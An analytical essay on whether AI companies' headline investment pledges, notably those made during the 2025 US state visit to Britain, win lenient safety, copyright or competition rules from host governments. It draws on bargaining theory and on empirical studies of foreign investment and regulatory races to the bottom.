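# Do AI firms' investment pledges buy lenient rules from host governments?

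## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), or rent out the computing power behind it, regularly announce very large investments in data centres and offices, often beside a head of government. The governments that welcome the money also decide how strictly to regulate the companies. In September 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit to the United Kingdom, American technology firms announced investments there worth "a combined £31 billion", according to the UK government's press release of 16 September, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*. Nolan (2025), in *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments*, reported that some people in Britain feared the money came with an unstated expectation of light regulation for AI and for large technology firms in general.

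Other commentators assumed the firms would get something in return. Davies (2025), in *The UK's £31bn tech deal with the US might sound great*, a Guardian opinion piece, wrote that the firms "are not charities" and expected them to want something back, while conceding that nobody yet knew what. In *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, two researchers at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, wrote that it was unclear what the firms had received, and that the pomp of the visit had pushed aside difficult debates on tax, AI safety and data protection. Liz Kendall, the new technology secretary, said the deal contained no guarantees on scrapping the UK's tax on large technology firms, or on copyright for AI companies. Whittle (2025), in *The tech prosperity deal is huge*, asked whether this amounted to a guarantee that the tax would survive undiluted. It does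 not, because a minister can truthfully deny a bargain and still treat the firms leniently a year later.

### From announcement to money

A *headline pledge* is a publicly announced sum that a firm says it will or may invest in a place, whether or not a contract binds the firm to do so. The £31 billion consisted of headline pledges. Officials wrote that the money had "been injected into the UK today", although the firms planned to spend much of it over several years.

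*Realised investment* is money spent, or capacity built and running, that an outsider can confirm from records other than the announcement. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told reporters during the visit that the company would "be good for every cent of this investment". Only later records can show whether the company kept that promise. By October 2026, firms had abandoned some of the pledges that went with the visit, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*.

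The *host government* is the government of the place where the firm would invest. This can be the firm's home government, so the US federal government is the host when an American company promises to build in Texas.

*Additionality* is the part of an investment that would not have happened without a given policy or deal. Whittle observes that AI firms need data centres and are building them all over the world, so many of the British announcements involved money the firms had to spend somewhere. Whittle still considers winning it for Britain an achievement. An investment can therefore be additional for one country but not for the world.

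MPs asked two of the companies about this in February 2026, when the technology deal between the two governments was suspended. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward of Microsoft called the deal "helpful in focusing our attention" but said the company's investment "continues irrespective of the technology prosperity deal". Ben Richardson of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI, said the company had decided before the deal to build two British sites, and that the announcement then gave "reassurance and comfort" about a third. This testimony suggests that the deal itself added little. But executives have an interest in telling MPs that their company needed no favours, and an investment that did not depend on the deal may still have depended on something else, such as an expectation that British AI rules would stay light.

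Additionality concerns what a firm would have invested without the policy, whereas the question of whether pledges buy lenient rules concerns what the policy would have been without the pledge. A pledge can buy a lenient rule even if the investment is not additional, because a government may soften the rule to secure money that it doesn't realize the firm would have spent anyway.

### Regulatory forbearance

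*Regulatory forbearance* is a host government's choice not to make, apply or enforce a rule as strictly as it had planned or as its law allows. Regulating less than neighbouring countries does not by itself count as forbearance. Milward told the committee that the British approach to AI sits between the American and European ones, but this comparison does not establish whether Britain has shown forbearance. The term implies neither approval nor criticism, since it also covers dropping a badly designed rule. Milward argued that pausing before regulating AI had "served the UK extremely well".

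Forbearance takes four forms. Digital services taxes, levied on what large online firms earn from a country's users, illustrate most of them. The first three examples come from Global Trade Alert, which tracks governments' trade measures, and the last is invented.

- A rule not made: the French government reportedly held back from raising its digital services tax in the 2026 budget, despite a parliamentary vote in October 2025.
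- A rule delayed: Brazil reportedly put off a digital services tax bill because of trade negotiations, and introduced it only in July 2025.
- An exemption granted: Pakistan suspended its 5% tax on digital proceeds for foreign firms in July 2025.
- A rule not enforced: a regulator with the power to fine a platform for unsafe content receives good evidence of a breach and opens no case.

The three real cases arose under American trade pressure, so they illustrate forbearance but are not evidence about investment pledges. Repealing a rule belongs in the same category as never making it, since both leave the host without the rule. Canada, for example, rescinded its 3% tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks with the United States going.

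Whether a rule counts as delayed or as never made can depend on when one looks, because a delay with no end date eventually amounts to not making the rule. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, wrote that the UK government had "quashed" its plans for an AI bill, while Just Security, an American law and policy journal, described a delay. In December 2026 campaigners were still protesting the government's "continued failure" to regulate AI on human-rights lines, in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

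### What the firms have at stake

Safety rules govern what a developer must test, disclose or change before and after it releases an AI system. The British bill would have required companies to hand over their large AI models, which for many are their most valuable asset. Such a duty can slow a release, and it gives officials grounds to ask for changes. Firms care about the type of rule as much as its strictness. Milward distinguished rules on models, which cover what customers should know about a model's abilities and limits, from rules on uses, which treat face recognition for unlocking a computer differently from face recognition for picking military targets. Broadly, rules on models burden the developer, while rules on uses burden whoever deploys the system. Some firms want rules. Microsoft, on Milward's account, has drafted its own AI bill because customers are more willing to buy products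 they trust.

Copyright rules affect how much AI developers pay for training data. Developers copy enormous collections of text, images and other works to train their models, and copyright law ordinarily lets owners demand payment for a licence to copy. A *text and data mining exception* lets people copy works for computer analysis, which may include AI training, without a licence. If the exception is narrow or missing, developers must negotiate with publishers, artists and record companies, leave their work out, or risk a lawsuit. A broad exception lets developers use the works for free, but owners lose the licence fees, so ministers find the subject awkward. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported in *UK minister defends digital tax after Trump visit yields US tech investments* that, after the September 2025 announcements, Kendall signalled that the firms had no guarantee of free use of copyrighted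 material for training.

Competition rules decide how far a large firm may use its position in one market to gain ground in another, and which rivals it may buy. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the competition regulator give a firm *strategic market status*, a legal label for lasting market power, and then set conduct rules for that firm. According to Nolan, the Trump administration complained that the Act unfairly targets American technology giants. Common Dreams reported that Nick Dearden, a campaigner against the state visit, said some of the executives travelling with Trump wanted it to be easier "to acquire and merge with each other". An opponent's account deserves some caution, but the industry has also asked for looser competition rules itself. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, used its website Project DISCO to call for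 "moderating approaches to regulating AI, online markets and online safety". Competition rules also divide the industry, which safety rules need not do. The strictest duties fall on the few richest firms, which can make the largest pledges, and smaller rivals may welcome those duties.

### What a "yes" requires

An investment pledge has bought a lenient rule only if the host government softened the rule, considered the investment when doing so, and would otherwise have kept the rule stricter.

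Some suspected cases of leniency can be ruled out at the start because the rule was never softened. The UK's digital services tax, a 2% levy on certain revenues, is the rule that American officials have attacked most persistently. Starmer's government almost cut it in return for lower tariffs, according to Kirkwood, but the tax stayed in place, so it doesn't count as a concession.

Whether a government weighed the investment is harder to see, because it depends on how ministers and officials reached their decision. A general wish for growth is weak evidence that it did, while an official's note advising that a particular bill would put a particular data centre at risk would be strong evidence. Most of the evidence outsiders have falls between the two.

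The last condition is that the rules would have been stricter without the pledge. Hersey (2025), in *Where now for UK AI regulation*, read the technology deal as drawing Britain closer to American policy, but also said that the UK was "in no rush to regulate AI anyway". If that is right, a minister could have shelved a rule with the investment in mind and the pledge would still have made no difference to the outcome.

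The answer can be yes even if the firm builds nothing, since a government can relax its rules in return for a promise that the firm later breaks. It can also be yes without a secret agreement or any misconduct, since ministers may lawfully decide that a data centre is worth more to the country than a rule.

### Five links between a pledge and a lenient rule

A pledge and a lenient rule can occur together for five reasons. The pledge may have bought the rule through an explicit exchange, an implicit exchange or a threat to withhold investment. Alternatively, a common cause may have produced both, or the lenient rule may have led to the pledge. These last two cases don't count as buying the rule, although they may look the same from outside as the first three.

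In an *explicit exchange*, one side offers investment and the other offers a lenient rule in return. The medicines agreement between Britain and the United States comes close to this. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* presents changes to medicines pricing, a commitment to 0% tariffs on British drug exports and more investment by the industry as parts of one partnership. Even there, only the US government could grant the tariff relief, and only the companies could make the investment. The two countries' technology deal of September 2025 contains no such exchange. It is a *memorandum of understanding*, a signed statement of shared intentions that is usually not legally binding, and Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) explains that it commits neither government to specific changes in law or policy.

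In an *implicit exchange*, the host softens a rule because it expects this to secure or keep investment, but nobody states a deal. The memorandum's wording would suit such an exchange. The governments undertook to work together on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", which lawyers in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought could shape British law in the coming years. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wanted to pitch Britain to investors by choosing light-touch regulation in areas such as AI, according to the Reuters story *UK and US agree $42 billion tech pact to mark Trump's visit*. This is evidence of motive, but it concerns investors in general and no particular rule. An opinion article in The Independent mentioned "noises" that Britain was expected to walk back some of its rules in return for the spending, but this is hearsay until someone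 names the rule.

A firm can also make a *threat to withhold investment*, telling the host that it will freeze a project or build in another country unless the host drops or weakens a rule. The threat works as well with money the firm has already announced as with new money, so a pledge can influence the host both when the firm makes it and later, when the firm might withdraw it. The firm may not have to state the threat if ministers can work out the danger for themselves. The 100% tariffs that the United States has threatened against countries introducing digital taxes are a separate matter, because that threat comes from a government and the host stands to lose exports.

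Such pressure matters more as a *common cause*, something that brings about both the pledge and the lenient rule. Two months before the state visit, the Centre for European Reform judged that London appeared to have made concessions on technology regulation to secure its trade deal with Washington. The firms had their own reasons to please the White House, and Whittle detects a sense that the visit let them earn political capital in the United States by promising money to Britain. On that reading, the government was lenient and the companies made their pledges to please Washington, not in exchange for each other. Global Trade Alert's records suggest that American influence extends beyond Britain. In the eight months after Trump's February 2025 memorandum against foreign digital taxes, it recorded less than half as many direct tax developments as in the eight months before. Pledges to any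 one country are unlikely to explain that fall.

US pressure and company investment have not always moved together. After the United States reportedly pulled out of the technology deal, ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* linked the dispute partly to Britain's digital tax, but two months later Microsoft and CoreWeave told MPs they would keep investing. Firms may also be behind a common cause of pledges and lenient rules, such as US pressure. *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses AI companies of turning contested regulatory questions into trade concessions that escape public scrutiny. If she is right, firms can get lenient rules abroad by lobbying in Washington, without needing an investment pledge.

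The remaining possibility is the *reverse order*, in which lenient rules attract the pledge. Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, seven months before the firms announced their billions, and had put its AI bill aside by the summer. This timing counts against the idea that the September pledges bought those decisions, but it doesn't quite rule it out. A government that loosens its rules in the hope of attracting investors, before any firm has promised anything, has still taken the investment into account, which makes it an implicit exchange. The reverse order covers only hosts that had other reasons to be lenient. Even then, a firm that comes for the light rules will want them to last, and once it has built, the host has a new reason to leave them alone. Richardson told the committee that CoreWeave wanted to know that a 15-year investment "is and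 will continue to be supported by Government".

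## Why a pledge could buy lenient rules, and why it could fail to

Richardson's remark that CoreWeave wanted lasting government support for a 15-year investment reflects a risk that economists and political scientists have studied since the 1970s, mostly in oil, copper and cars. A host government has to attract a company before it builds, but once the company has built something it cannot move, it depends on what the government decides. Scholars disagree about when an investor can win lenient rules and which rules it can win.

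### What a concession is worth to the host

Suppose a firm says it may build a data centre, and that it would be more likely to do so if the host softened a rule. A host that weighs the costs and benefits will concede when

A + V(p1 − p0) > C

- V is the net local benefit if the firm builds: wages, taxes and useful computing capacity, minus local costs such as the strain on the power supply.
- p1 is the chance that the firm builds if the host concedes, and p0 is the chance that it builds if the host refuses.
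- A is the political value of an announcement that depends on the concession, such as a prime minister's appearance beside a chief executive.
- C is the cost of the softer rule, such as authors' lost licence fees or a greater risk of harm from a poorly tested AI system.

The condition comes from comparing the benefit a host can expect if it refuses, p0 × V, with the benefit it can expect if it concedes, p1 × V + A − C. Conceding is better when the second amount is larger.

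For a project with V = £1bn, p1 = 0.5 and p0 = 0.4, the host can expect £400m if it refuses and £500m plus A minus C if it concedes. The concession is therefore worth £100m plus A before subtracting C, or about a tenth of the project's value if A is small. If the host conceded on ten such projects, it could expect five data centres instead of four. At a cost of £90m per concession, it would pay £900m for one extra data centre worth £1bn.

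The gap between p1 and p0 represents additionality. If a firm will build regardless of what the host does, p1 = p0 and only A is left to weigh against C. The formula uses V rather than the size of the headline pledge. V is usually much smaller, because a large part of what a firm spends on a data centre goes to chip makers elsewhere.

The firm knows p0 better than the host does, and it gains if the host guesses too low. If ministers believe that p0 is 0.1, the concession looks worth £400m plus A, which is four times its true worth if A is left out of both figures. A firm therefore has reason to describe its plans as uncertain while it is seeking concessions. Milward assured MPs that Microsoft would invest anyway when the company had less need to sound uncertain.

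A pledge can win a concession even if the firm never builds, because the host receives A on the day of the announcement and V only years later. If the firm has no intention of building, p1 and p0 are both zero, but the host will still concede if A is larger than C. Ministers may also count only part of C, since much of it can fall on people outside government or after the next election. If a softer rule costs authors £60m over ten years and ministers count only £10m of that loss, an announcement that they value at £20m is enough. Even a careful government will sometimes make a concession and get no investment. In the example above, half of the firms that receive the concession don't build, and each of them keeps the softer rule unless the host takes it back.

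Governments had trouble with unreliable investment plans long before AI. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist who directed a large study of multinational companies, observed in UNCTAD's *Transnational Corporations* (1999) that many governments in developing countries know about foreign investors' money only from the authorisations they issued. He called these "notoriously inaccurate guides" to what the investors did afterwards. A firm must at least apply for an authorisation, but it may not have to apply for anything to make a headline pledge.

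### Strong before building, weaker afterwards

Vernon is better known for the *obsolescing bargain*, which he introduced in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how it works. Before a firm enters, it can choose among several countries or has skills the host lacks, so the host offers it good terms. Once the firm has built, the host can hold its assets hostage. Over time the government sees less benefit in the firm's presence, especially if the project earns more than expected and the profits go abroad. Local companies may also learn enough to replace the firm. The host then demands more, from higher taxes to outright seizure, which makes the original bargain obsolete.

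Vernon returned to the idea in his last book, published in 1998. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) reports that he described governments competing to attract a plant and then, once the firm had entered, asking it "What have you done for me lately?"

Applied to AI, the theory implies that a firm gets its most lenient treatment between the pledge and the start of construction, and that the host grows stricter once the data centre is running. A firm that foresees this will ask for concessions early and hold back some of its spending.

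How far this applies depends on how much of a data centre its owner can remove. The building, cooling plant and grid connection have to stay, but the chips, which account for much of the cost, can be moved to another site or sold. Eden and colleagues cite a study of how oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program, which aimed to raise Canadian ownership of the industry. The companies enlisted the US government, moved their drilling rigs out of Canada and cancelled new investments. An AI firm could do the same, and chips are easier to move than rigs.

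Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the owner of a data centre must decide every few years whether to refill it. Each refill is a new investment that the host can lose. Eden and colleagues note that a firm that can offer a stream of new investments can keep its bargain from obsolescing, and Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concluded that bargains obsolesce very slowly where technology keeps changing. Kobrin reports that Vernon himself argued that a firm recovers its initial advantage when its industry's technology becomes more demanding or the efficient scale of production grows, both of which have happened in AI.

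Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where, by contrast, the government was strongest when the companies entered, because they wanted access to Mexican buyers. The companies gained power once they had ties with local suppliers and dealers. A host that wants data centres usually lacks this early advantage, because an AI company can sell its models in a country without building anything there. The host could recover it by requiring firms to process certain data locally, but that requirement is itself a strict rule.

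The obsolescing bargain also concerns a narrower set of rules than those at issue here. Vernon had in mind demands on the project itself, such as taxes on a mine or a share in it. The equivalents for a data centre are electricity prices, planning conditions and local taxes. A host could threaten a data centre in order to change how its owner tests AI models, but the threat would work only if the owner valued that site more than its freedom to release models as it likes.

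### Investing to head off a rule

In Vernon's theory, the firm wants good terms for the investment itself. Trade economists have a different theory, in which the firm invests to protect its exports. Jagdish Bhagwati coined the phrase *quid pro quo foreign investment* in the 1980s, and he and several co-authors developed the idea in a series of papers, including one in 1987. A foreign company that fears a country will restrict imports of its goods builds a factory there, perhaps even at a loss, to make the restriction less likely.

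*Protectionist Threats and Foreign Direct Investment* (Blonigen and Feenstra, 1997) gives a clear example from June 1995. The United States was threatening prohibitive tariffs on Japanese luxury cars, and Japanese carmakers promised to expand their American plants substantially. The two countries averted a trade war, although the dispute was supposedly about American firms' access to the Japanese market.

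The investment can win the goodwill of the government that would impose the restriction, or it can placate the people asking for it, such as rival firms, trade unions and towns that fear losing jobs. For AI firms, the exports are models and cloud services, the threatened restriction is a safety, copyright or competition rule, and the factory is a data centre. A new car plant employs some of the people who might otherwise demand protection, but a data centre gives nothing to a novelist who wants to be paid for training data, or to a smaller software company that wants a dominant rival restrained. So an AI pledge has to work almost entirely through the government's goodwill, while these groups keep asking for the rule.

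Blonigen and Feenstra looked for signs that would distinguish this motive from a more ordinary one, which they call anticipatory tariff jumping. A firm that expects a barrier may build inside it in advance so that it can keep selling. It is preparing for a strict rule, not trying to prevent one. An AI company might likewise build in Europe because it expects European customers to insist on keeping their data there. Two of the signs also apply to AI.

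A firm that wants goodwill has reason to build something new rather than buy a local company. A new plant creates jobs at once and publicly, while any job losses it causes are scattered and come later. An acquisition brings no such benefit and can cause resentment. AI firms' emphasis on new sites, opened or announced beside ministers, could reflect a search for goodwill, but it could also reflect a need for more computing capacity.

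A pledge's influence may also depend on who makes the decision. Under American trade law at the time, the president made the final decision in escape clause cases, whereas antidumping duties followed automatically from an affirmative finding. Blonigen and Feenstra expected investment to respond more strongly to the threat of an escape clause case, because politics could still affect the outcome, and they found this pattern in data on Japanese firms. In Britain, ministers decide whether to bring forward an AI bill or a new copyright exception, while the competition regulator decides whether a firm has strategic market status, under criteria set in law. If the theory is right, pledges should influence bills more than they influence the regulator's findings.

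Even a firm with this motive may decide not to invest. Dinopoulos (1989), in *Quid Pro Quo Foreign Investment*, showed how firms in industries with limited competition change their trade and investment in response to a threat of future protection. Drawing on that work, Blonigen and Feenstra explain that firms may hold back because, if one firm's investment prevents a restriction, every exporter in the industry gains, including those that spent nothing. A broad text and data mining exception would help every AI developer, so each has an incentive to let another pay for it. Approving a merger, or deciding not to impose conduct rules on a particular company, helps one or two firms. By this reasoning, firms should be readiest to spend on favours that their rivals can't share. That conflicts with the point about ministers, since the rules that ministers control most directly, on safety and copyright,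 are also the ones whose softening benefits the whole industry. Announcing pledges together, as the American firms did during the 2025 state visit, might ease the problem by spreading the cost.

*Foreign Investment with Endogenous Protection* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) gives reason to doubt that a pledge alone can buy anything. In its model, foreign firms first decide whether to build plants in a country. The government then chooses a tariff, weighing campaign contributions from domestic producers against the welfare of the average voter. Plants influence this choice because, when they supply much of the market, protecting domestic producers from imports achieves less. Nobody has to keep a promise, since the government sets the tariff it prefers once the plants are there. An announcement without a plant changes nothing in this model, because the government can see what firms have built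 before it sets the tariff. AI pledges can have more influence than this only because governments also value the announcement and often decide on rules before construction starts.

### Conceding without being asked

Vernon's and Bhagwati's theories describe particular firms dealing with a government. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business in general holds a "privileged position" in politics that doesn't depend on any deal. Private companies decide where to invest and whom to employ, and a government can forbid them to do certain things but cannot order them to expand. Voters punish governments for lost jobs, so officials try to keep companies confident even when no one lobbies them. Political scientists call this the *structural power* of business. *Politics is no Match for Business* uses Lindblom's argument to explain how the social democratic government of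 the German state of Brandenburg dealt with Elon Musk, whose company Tesla opened a large factory there.

In the decision model, an official in this position considers every investor who might be watching as well as the one data centre, so V becomes the value of all the investment that a reputation for strict rules might deter. This implies that leniency can come before any pledge and benefit firms that have promised nothing, and that the size of a particular pledge matters little. Starmer's wish to attract investors with light-touch regulation fits this account better than it fits an exchange for any one company's money.

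The theory has difficulty explaining why companies often lose political battles. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper 2015) notes that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile these defeats with the state's supposed dependence on investors. Culpepper prefers to treat structural power as something that varies from case to case. *Structural Power without the Structure*, which defends a more class-centred view, describes the older theory he rejects as one in which markets discipline policymakers automatically and the owners of capital almost always win. Culpepper's version is more useful for AI rules, because a theory in which business always wins can't explain why Britain kept its digital services tax.

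Public attention varies by issue. In a later article, Culpepper examined how "noisy" politics, in which populist politicians and the media take up an issue, challenges the power of business. Few voters follow technical conduct rules for online markets, but copyright draws in musicians and authors with large audiences, so the same pledge should buy less on copyright. Publicity can also work against the firm. Launching a pledge with a head of government gives ministers A, but it prompts journalists and opponents to ask what the company received in return, as they did in Britain within days of the state visit. That scrutiny makes a concession politically riskier for ministers, so a publicised pledge may buy less than a quiet conversation would.

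Structural power also depends on whether a company can escape a rule by going elsewhere. Farrell and Newman (2015), in *Structuring Power*, argue that regulators can change companies' exit options by extending the reach of their own rules or by reshaping the rules of other places. This is especially relevant to AI because models are easy to sell across borders. A safety rule can apply to every model sold in a country, wherever it was trained and wherever it runs, so a developer cannot escape the rule by building its data centre abroad. It could still cancel the project in protest, but it would lose a site it presumably wanted and would still have to obey the rule. To escape, it would have to stop selling in the country, and it could threaten to do that even if it had never pledged a data centre.

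Copyright works differently, because a country's law mainly governs copying on its territory. A developer facing strict rules in Britain can train its model in Texas and sell the result to British customers. The host may then lose the training work without gaining the licence fees. A firm can therefore credibly argue that a data centre meant for training depends on a copyright exception. The argument is much weaker for a data centre that only runs finished models, and a pledge that doesn't distinguish between the two lets a firm use the stronger argument for both.

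### Fear of legal claims

*Regulatory chill* occurs when a government holds back or weakens a rule because it fears that an investor will claim compensation. Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring such a claim before an international tribunal instead of the host's courts. Even a government that expects to win may hesitate, because cases last for years and are expensive to defend. In the best-known example, Philip Morris brought a claim under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong after Australia required plain cigarette packaging. New Zealand's government, which planned a similar law, said it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015, and New Zealand passed its law the following year.

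The threat of a claim adds a cost to refusing a concession. If keeping a strict rule means £10m in legal fees and a 10% chance of a £500m award against the host, the host's expected cost is £60m. In the earlier example, this would raise the value of the concession from £100m to £160m, plus A.

Regulatory chill reverses the timing that Vernon described. A treaty generally protects investments such as land, permits, contracts and money already spent, but not a press release, so the firm's legal position strengthens as it builds. If chill were the main force, hosts would become more cautious about regulating once data centres were running, and a pledge that never got past the announcement would not win lenient rules.

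This theory is weakest for AI data centres, however. The United States has no investment treaty with the United Kingdom or India, and its trade agreement with Australia gives investors no right to bring such claims. It has treaties with some eastern members of the European Union but none with the Union as a whole. An American company could try to invest through a subsidiary in a country that does have a treaty, but a tribunal threw out Philip Morris's claim against Australia because the company had moved its Australian business under its Hong Kong company when the dispute was already in sight. A company building in its own country can't use such a treaty. A firm would also struggle to argue that a duty to test AI models or pay for training data had destroyed the value of a data centre. A contract for a particular site could create a similar fear if the government had promised to compensate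 the firm for later changes in the law.

### Why neither side can trust the other

Unlike an ordinary sale, an exchange of investment for lenient rules can't be enforced in court. A government can't sue a company for breaking a headline pledge, and a company can't stop a legislature from passing a law. In Britain, one Parliament can't bind the next. The side that acts first therefore takes the risk. The firm can cancel after the host softens a rule, and the host can tighten a rule after the firm builds. Grossman and Helpman note in a footnote that firms have to judge a country by the politics they expect after they have built, because plants are often irreversible while governments can change policy at will.

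Distrust reduces what each side will offer. Suppose the firm in the earlier example thinks there is an even chance that the next government will restore the strict rule, which would make the concession worthless to it. The concession then raises its chance of building from 0.4 to 0.45 instead of 0.5, and is worth £50m plus A to the host. If the host also suspects that the firm is exaggerating its readiness to build, it will lower its estimate of p1 further. With enough doubt on both sides, only A is left, which neither side can take back after the announcement. This is a reason to expect large announcements in exchange for small or temporary concessions.

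Both sides can limit the risk. A firm can build a site in phases and see how the host behaves before starting the next phase. A host can attach a *clawback*, a contract term that lets it recover money or benefits if the investor doesn't deliver. Clawbacks work well for grants and tax breaks but badly for rules, since a host that withdraws a copyright exception can stop future copying but can't easily undo the training of existing models. A host that wants protection against cancelled projects should therefore prefer to give way on a rule it can reinstate. Delaying a bill suits this purpose better than abolishing a regulator's powers, because ministers can bring the bill back if the firm fails to build. That threat is limited, though, because reviving a bill takes parliamentary time and ministers may by then be trying to attract other companies.

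Repeated dealing makes promises more believable. Eden and colleagues propose replacing the obsolescing bargain with a *political bargaining model*, in which firms and governments negotiate repeatedly over many policies and their goals may partly coincide. A firm that cancels one project may want a grid connection for another, and a government that breaks its word will have to negotiate with other investors later. This gives each side a reason to keep its promises, but the reason weakens when one side expects to need the other less, for example when a minister is about to leave office or a company has decided to put its next data centres in another country.

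## What studies of earlier investment deals found

Most quantitative studies of bargains between investors and host governments concern factories. Researchers have usually counted plants that companies built or bought, so their results apply more to investments actually made than to announced pledges. The rules they studied, mainly import tariffs, employment law and local taxes, differ a good deal from a duty to test AI models.

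### Japanese plants and American tariffs

Japanese manufacturers had a strong motive to please Washington in the 1980s. Blonigen and Feenstra cite a survey by Japan's trade ministry of firms that invested abroad between 1980 and 1986, many of which gave "avoiding trade friction" as a reason. To test whether this pattern was general, they counted Japanese investments in 299 narrowly defined American industries in each year from 1981 to 1988. They used the number of deals rather than their value because their source gave a dollar value for only half to two-thirds of them, so a small workshop counts as much as a car plant in their results.

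Nobody can observe the threat of a tariff directly, so Blonigen and Feenstra estimated the chance that the United States would impose new protection against Japanese products in each industry. They based the estimates on factors such as import growth, union membership and earlier cases against other countries. They then checked whether Japanese firms invested more the following year in industries where that chance was higher.

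When the chance of escape clause protection, on which the president had the final say, rose from 5% to 10%, the firms' expected number of new plants, expansions and other investments apart from takeovers rose by about 32%. Takeovers showed no reliable response. The same rise in the chance of antidumping duties went with an increase of about 30% in non-takeover investments. Blonigen and Feenstra read the larger response to the escape clause as a sign that firms wanted political goodwill, but their estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 32% from 30%. The firms' preference for new plants over takeovers is better evidence that they wanted goodwill.

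Blonigen and Feenstra have good evidence that Japanese firms invested in response to the threat of protection, but thin evidence that the investment reduced protection. Taking antidumping duties and escape clause protection together, they found no significant link between earlier Japanese investment and later protection. For antidumping duties alone, more investment went with a slightly higher chance of duties the next year. They found the predicted effect only for new plants and expansions, which lowered the chance of escape clause protection a year later. However, the same kind of investment made three years earlier went with a higher chance of escape clause protection, a result they call inexplicable. The finding also rests on very few events, since their list of cases shows escape clause protection against Japanese goods in only about a dozen of 2,392 industry-years.

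*Voting for Protection* (Blonigen and Figlio 2019, first published in 1998) found that members of Congress became more likely to vote for further trade protection when foreign investment into their state or district increased, the opposite of what Bhagwati's theory predicts.

One possible reason is that a foreign company's interests change once it produces inside the country. Blonigen, in *Research & Publications*, summarises a model he built with Yuka Ohno in which a foreign firm that is moving production to a country first raises its exports there to provoke trade barriers, which later hold back its foreign rivals. Goodman, Spar and Yoffie expected the effect to depend on the type of investment. They argued that a foreign company whose local plant complements its imports still wants open borders, and that its arrival would split an industry that had been united in asking for protection.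 Similarly, an AI company without data centres in a country might oppose a rule requiring local data processing, then favour it once it has built them there and its rivals haven't.

The best recent evidence that investment influences policy comes from Vietnam. Kim, Liao and Miyano (2023) linked foreign companies' new factories to the exact products that they and their affiliates shipped through Vietnamese customs, then compared tariff cuts in the 2015 trade agreement between Vietnam and South Korea (*Why FDI and Trade Politics Should Be Studied Together*, which appeared in 2026 as *How FDI Reshapes Host Markets' Trade Profile and Politics*). Products connected to foreign investment received a 44% larger cut from Vietnam, and a 27% larger cut from Korea, than similar products in the same industry. Less detailed data on agreements signed by almost forty countries showed a pattern consistent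 with this.

The effect was larger for older and more established projects. This fits poorly with the obsolescing bargain, the theory that an investor loses influence after it builds. It suggests that these companies' influence came from running factories, whose local suppliers and distributors wanted the same tariff cuts. Exports of the products involved roughly doubled within four years of the first investment, so Vietnam also had good reasons of its own to cut tariffs on them.

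A tariff cut on phone components makes a phone factory more productive, which benefits both host and investor, but a weaker AI safety rule does little for a data centre's output. Among the rules at issue for AI, a text and data mining exception is the most similar to the Vietnamese case, and only for a data centre that trains models.

### Whether countries undercut one another

A host might loosen its rules because a competitor has loosened its own, even if no company has asked. Economists call a series of such moves a race to the bottom. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, looked for one in data on 135 countries over 17 years. Their method, in simplified form, fits this equation:

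S = ρ × W + other factors

- S is the strength of one country's labour standards in a given year.
- W is the average strength of other countries' standards, with more weight on some competitors than on others.
- ρ (rho) measures how closely S follows W.

Research on labour standards found that countries tended to lower their standards when other countries lowered theirs. The link was clearer in enforcement than in the laws themselves. A researcher who reads only statutes would therefore miss much of the leniency, and could make the same mistake with AI rules that a regulator seldom enforces.

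However, ρ can also be positive because two countries strengthened union rights at the same time, rather than because both weakened them. In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) criticise earlier studies for not separating these cases, and they tested only whether a country's labour practices got worse after its competitors' practices did. They also identified competitors by the products each country exports and how much of them it sells, whereas Davies and Vadlamannati had used broader measures such as the size of each economy.

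With these changes, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no race to the bottom in two samples covering most of the world's states over nearly three decades. But they studied competition for export markets, and they say that competition for investment would need a separate analysis. Their result weakens Davies and Vadlamannati's interpretation but does not refute it.

Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom*, reached a firmer conclusion about employment protection, the rules that make it harder to dismiss workers. According to *race to bottom* (2014), a blog post about the study, he first tested whether American companies invested more in countries with weaker protection within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He then tested whether each country's protection moved with that of its nearest competitors. He found support for both claims, and the more mobile kinds of investment responded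 most to changes in the rules.

Olney's first finding is evidence that the order is reversed and lenient rules attract investment. It makes a host's fear of losing investors more reasonable, but it doesn't show that any investor bargained for the change. His second finding is closer to an implicit exchange, since a country that undercuts its neighbours presumably does so to attract investors. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's objection also applies to it, because countries can move together towards stricter rules as well as more lenient ones.

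Economic theory doesn't settle whether globalisation weakens or strengthens labour standards. Im and McLaren (2021) built a model that they say arguably favours finding a race to the bottom, but its prediction was still ambiguous. Their early tests found no strong evidence of an effect. In a later version, *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, they explain that globalisation raises incomes and that people want better labour standards as they get richer, which can outweigh the pressure to compete.

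The studies may disagree partly because some of them treat all labour rights as one thing. Janz and Messerschmidt argue that governments improve the rights that cost investors little and weaken those that cost them more. A single index of union rights would hide that pattern. In AI policy, a government could require labels on AI-generated images, which developers can add cheaply, while it shelves a rule on paying for training data. Counting new AI laws would then make the government look stricter, even though it had given developers a valuable concession.

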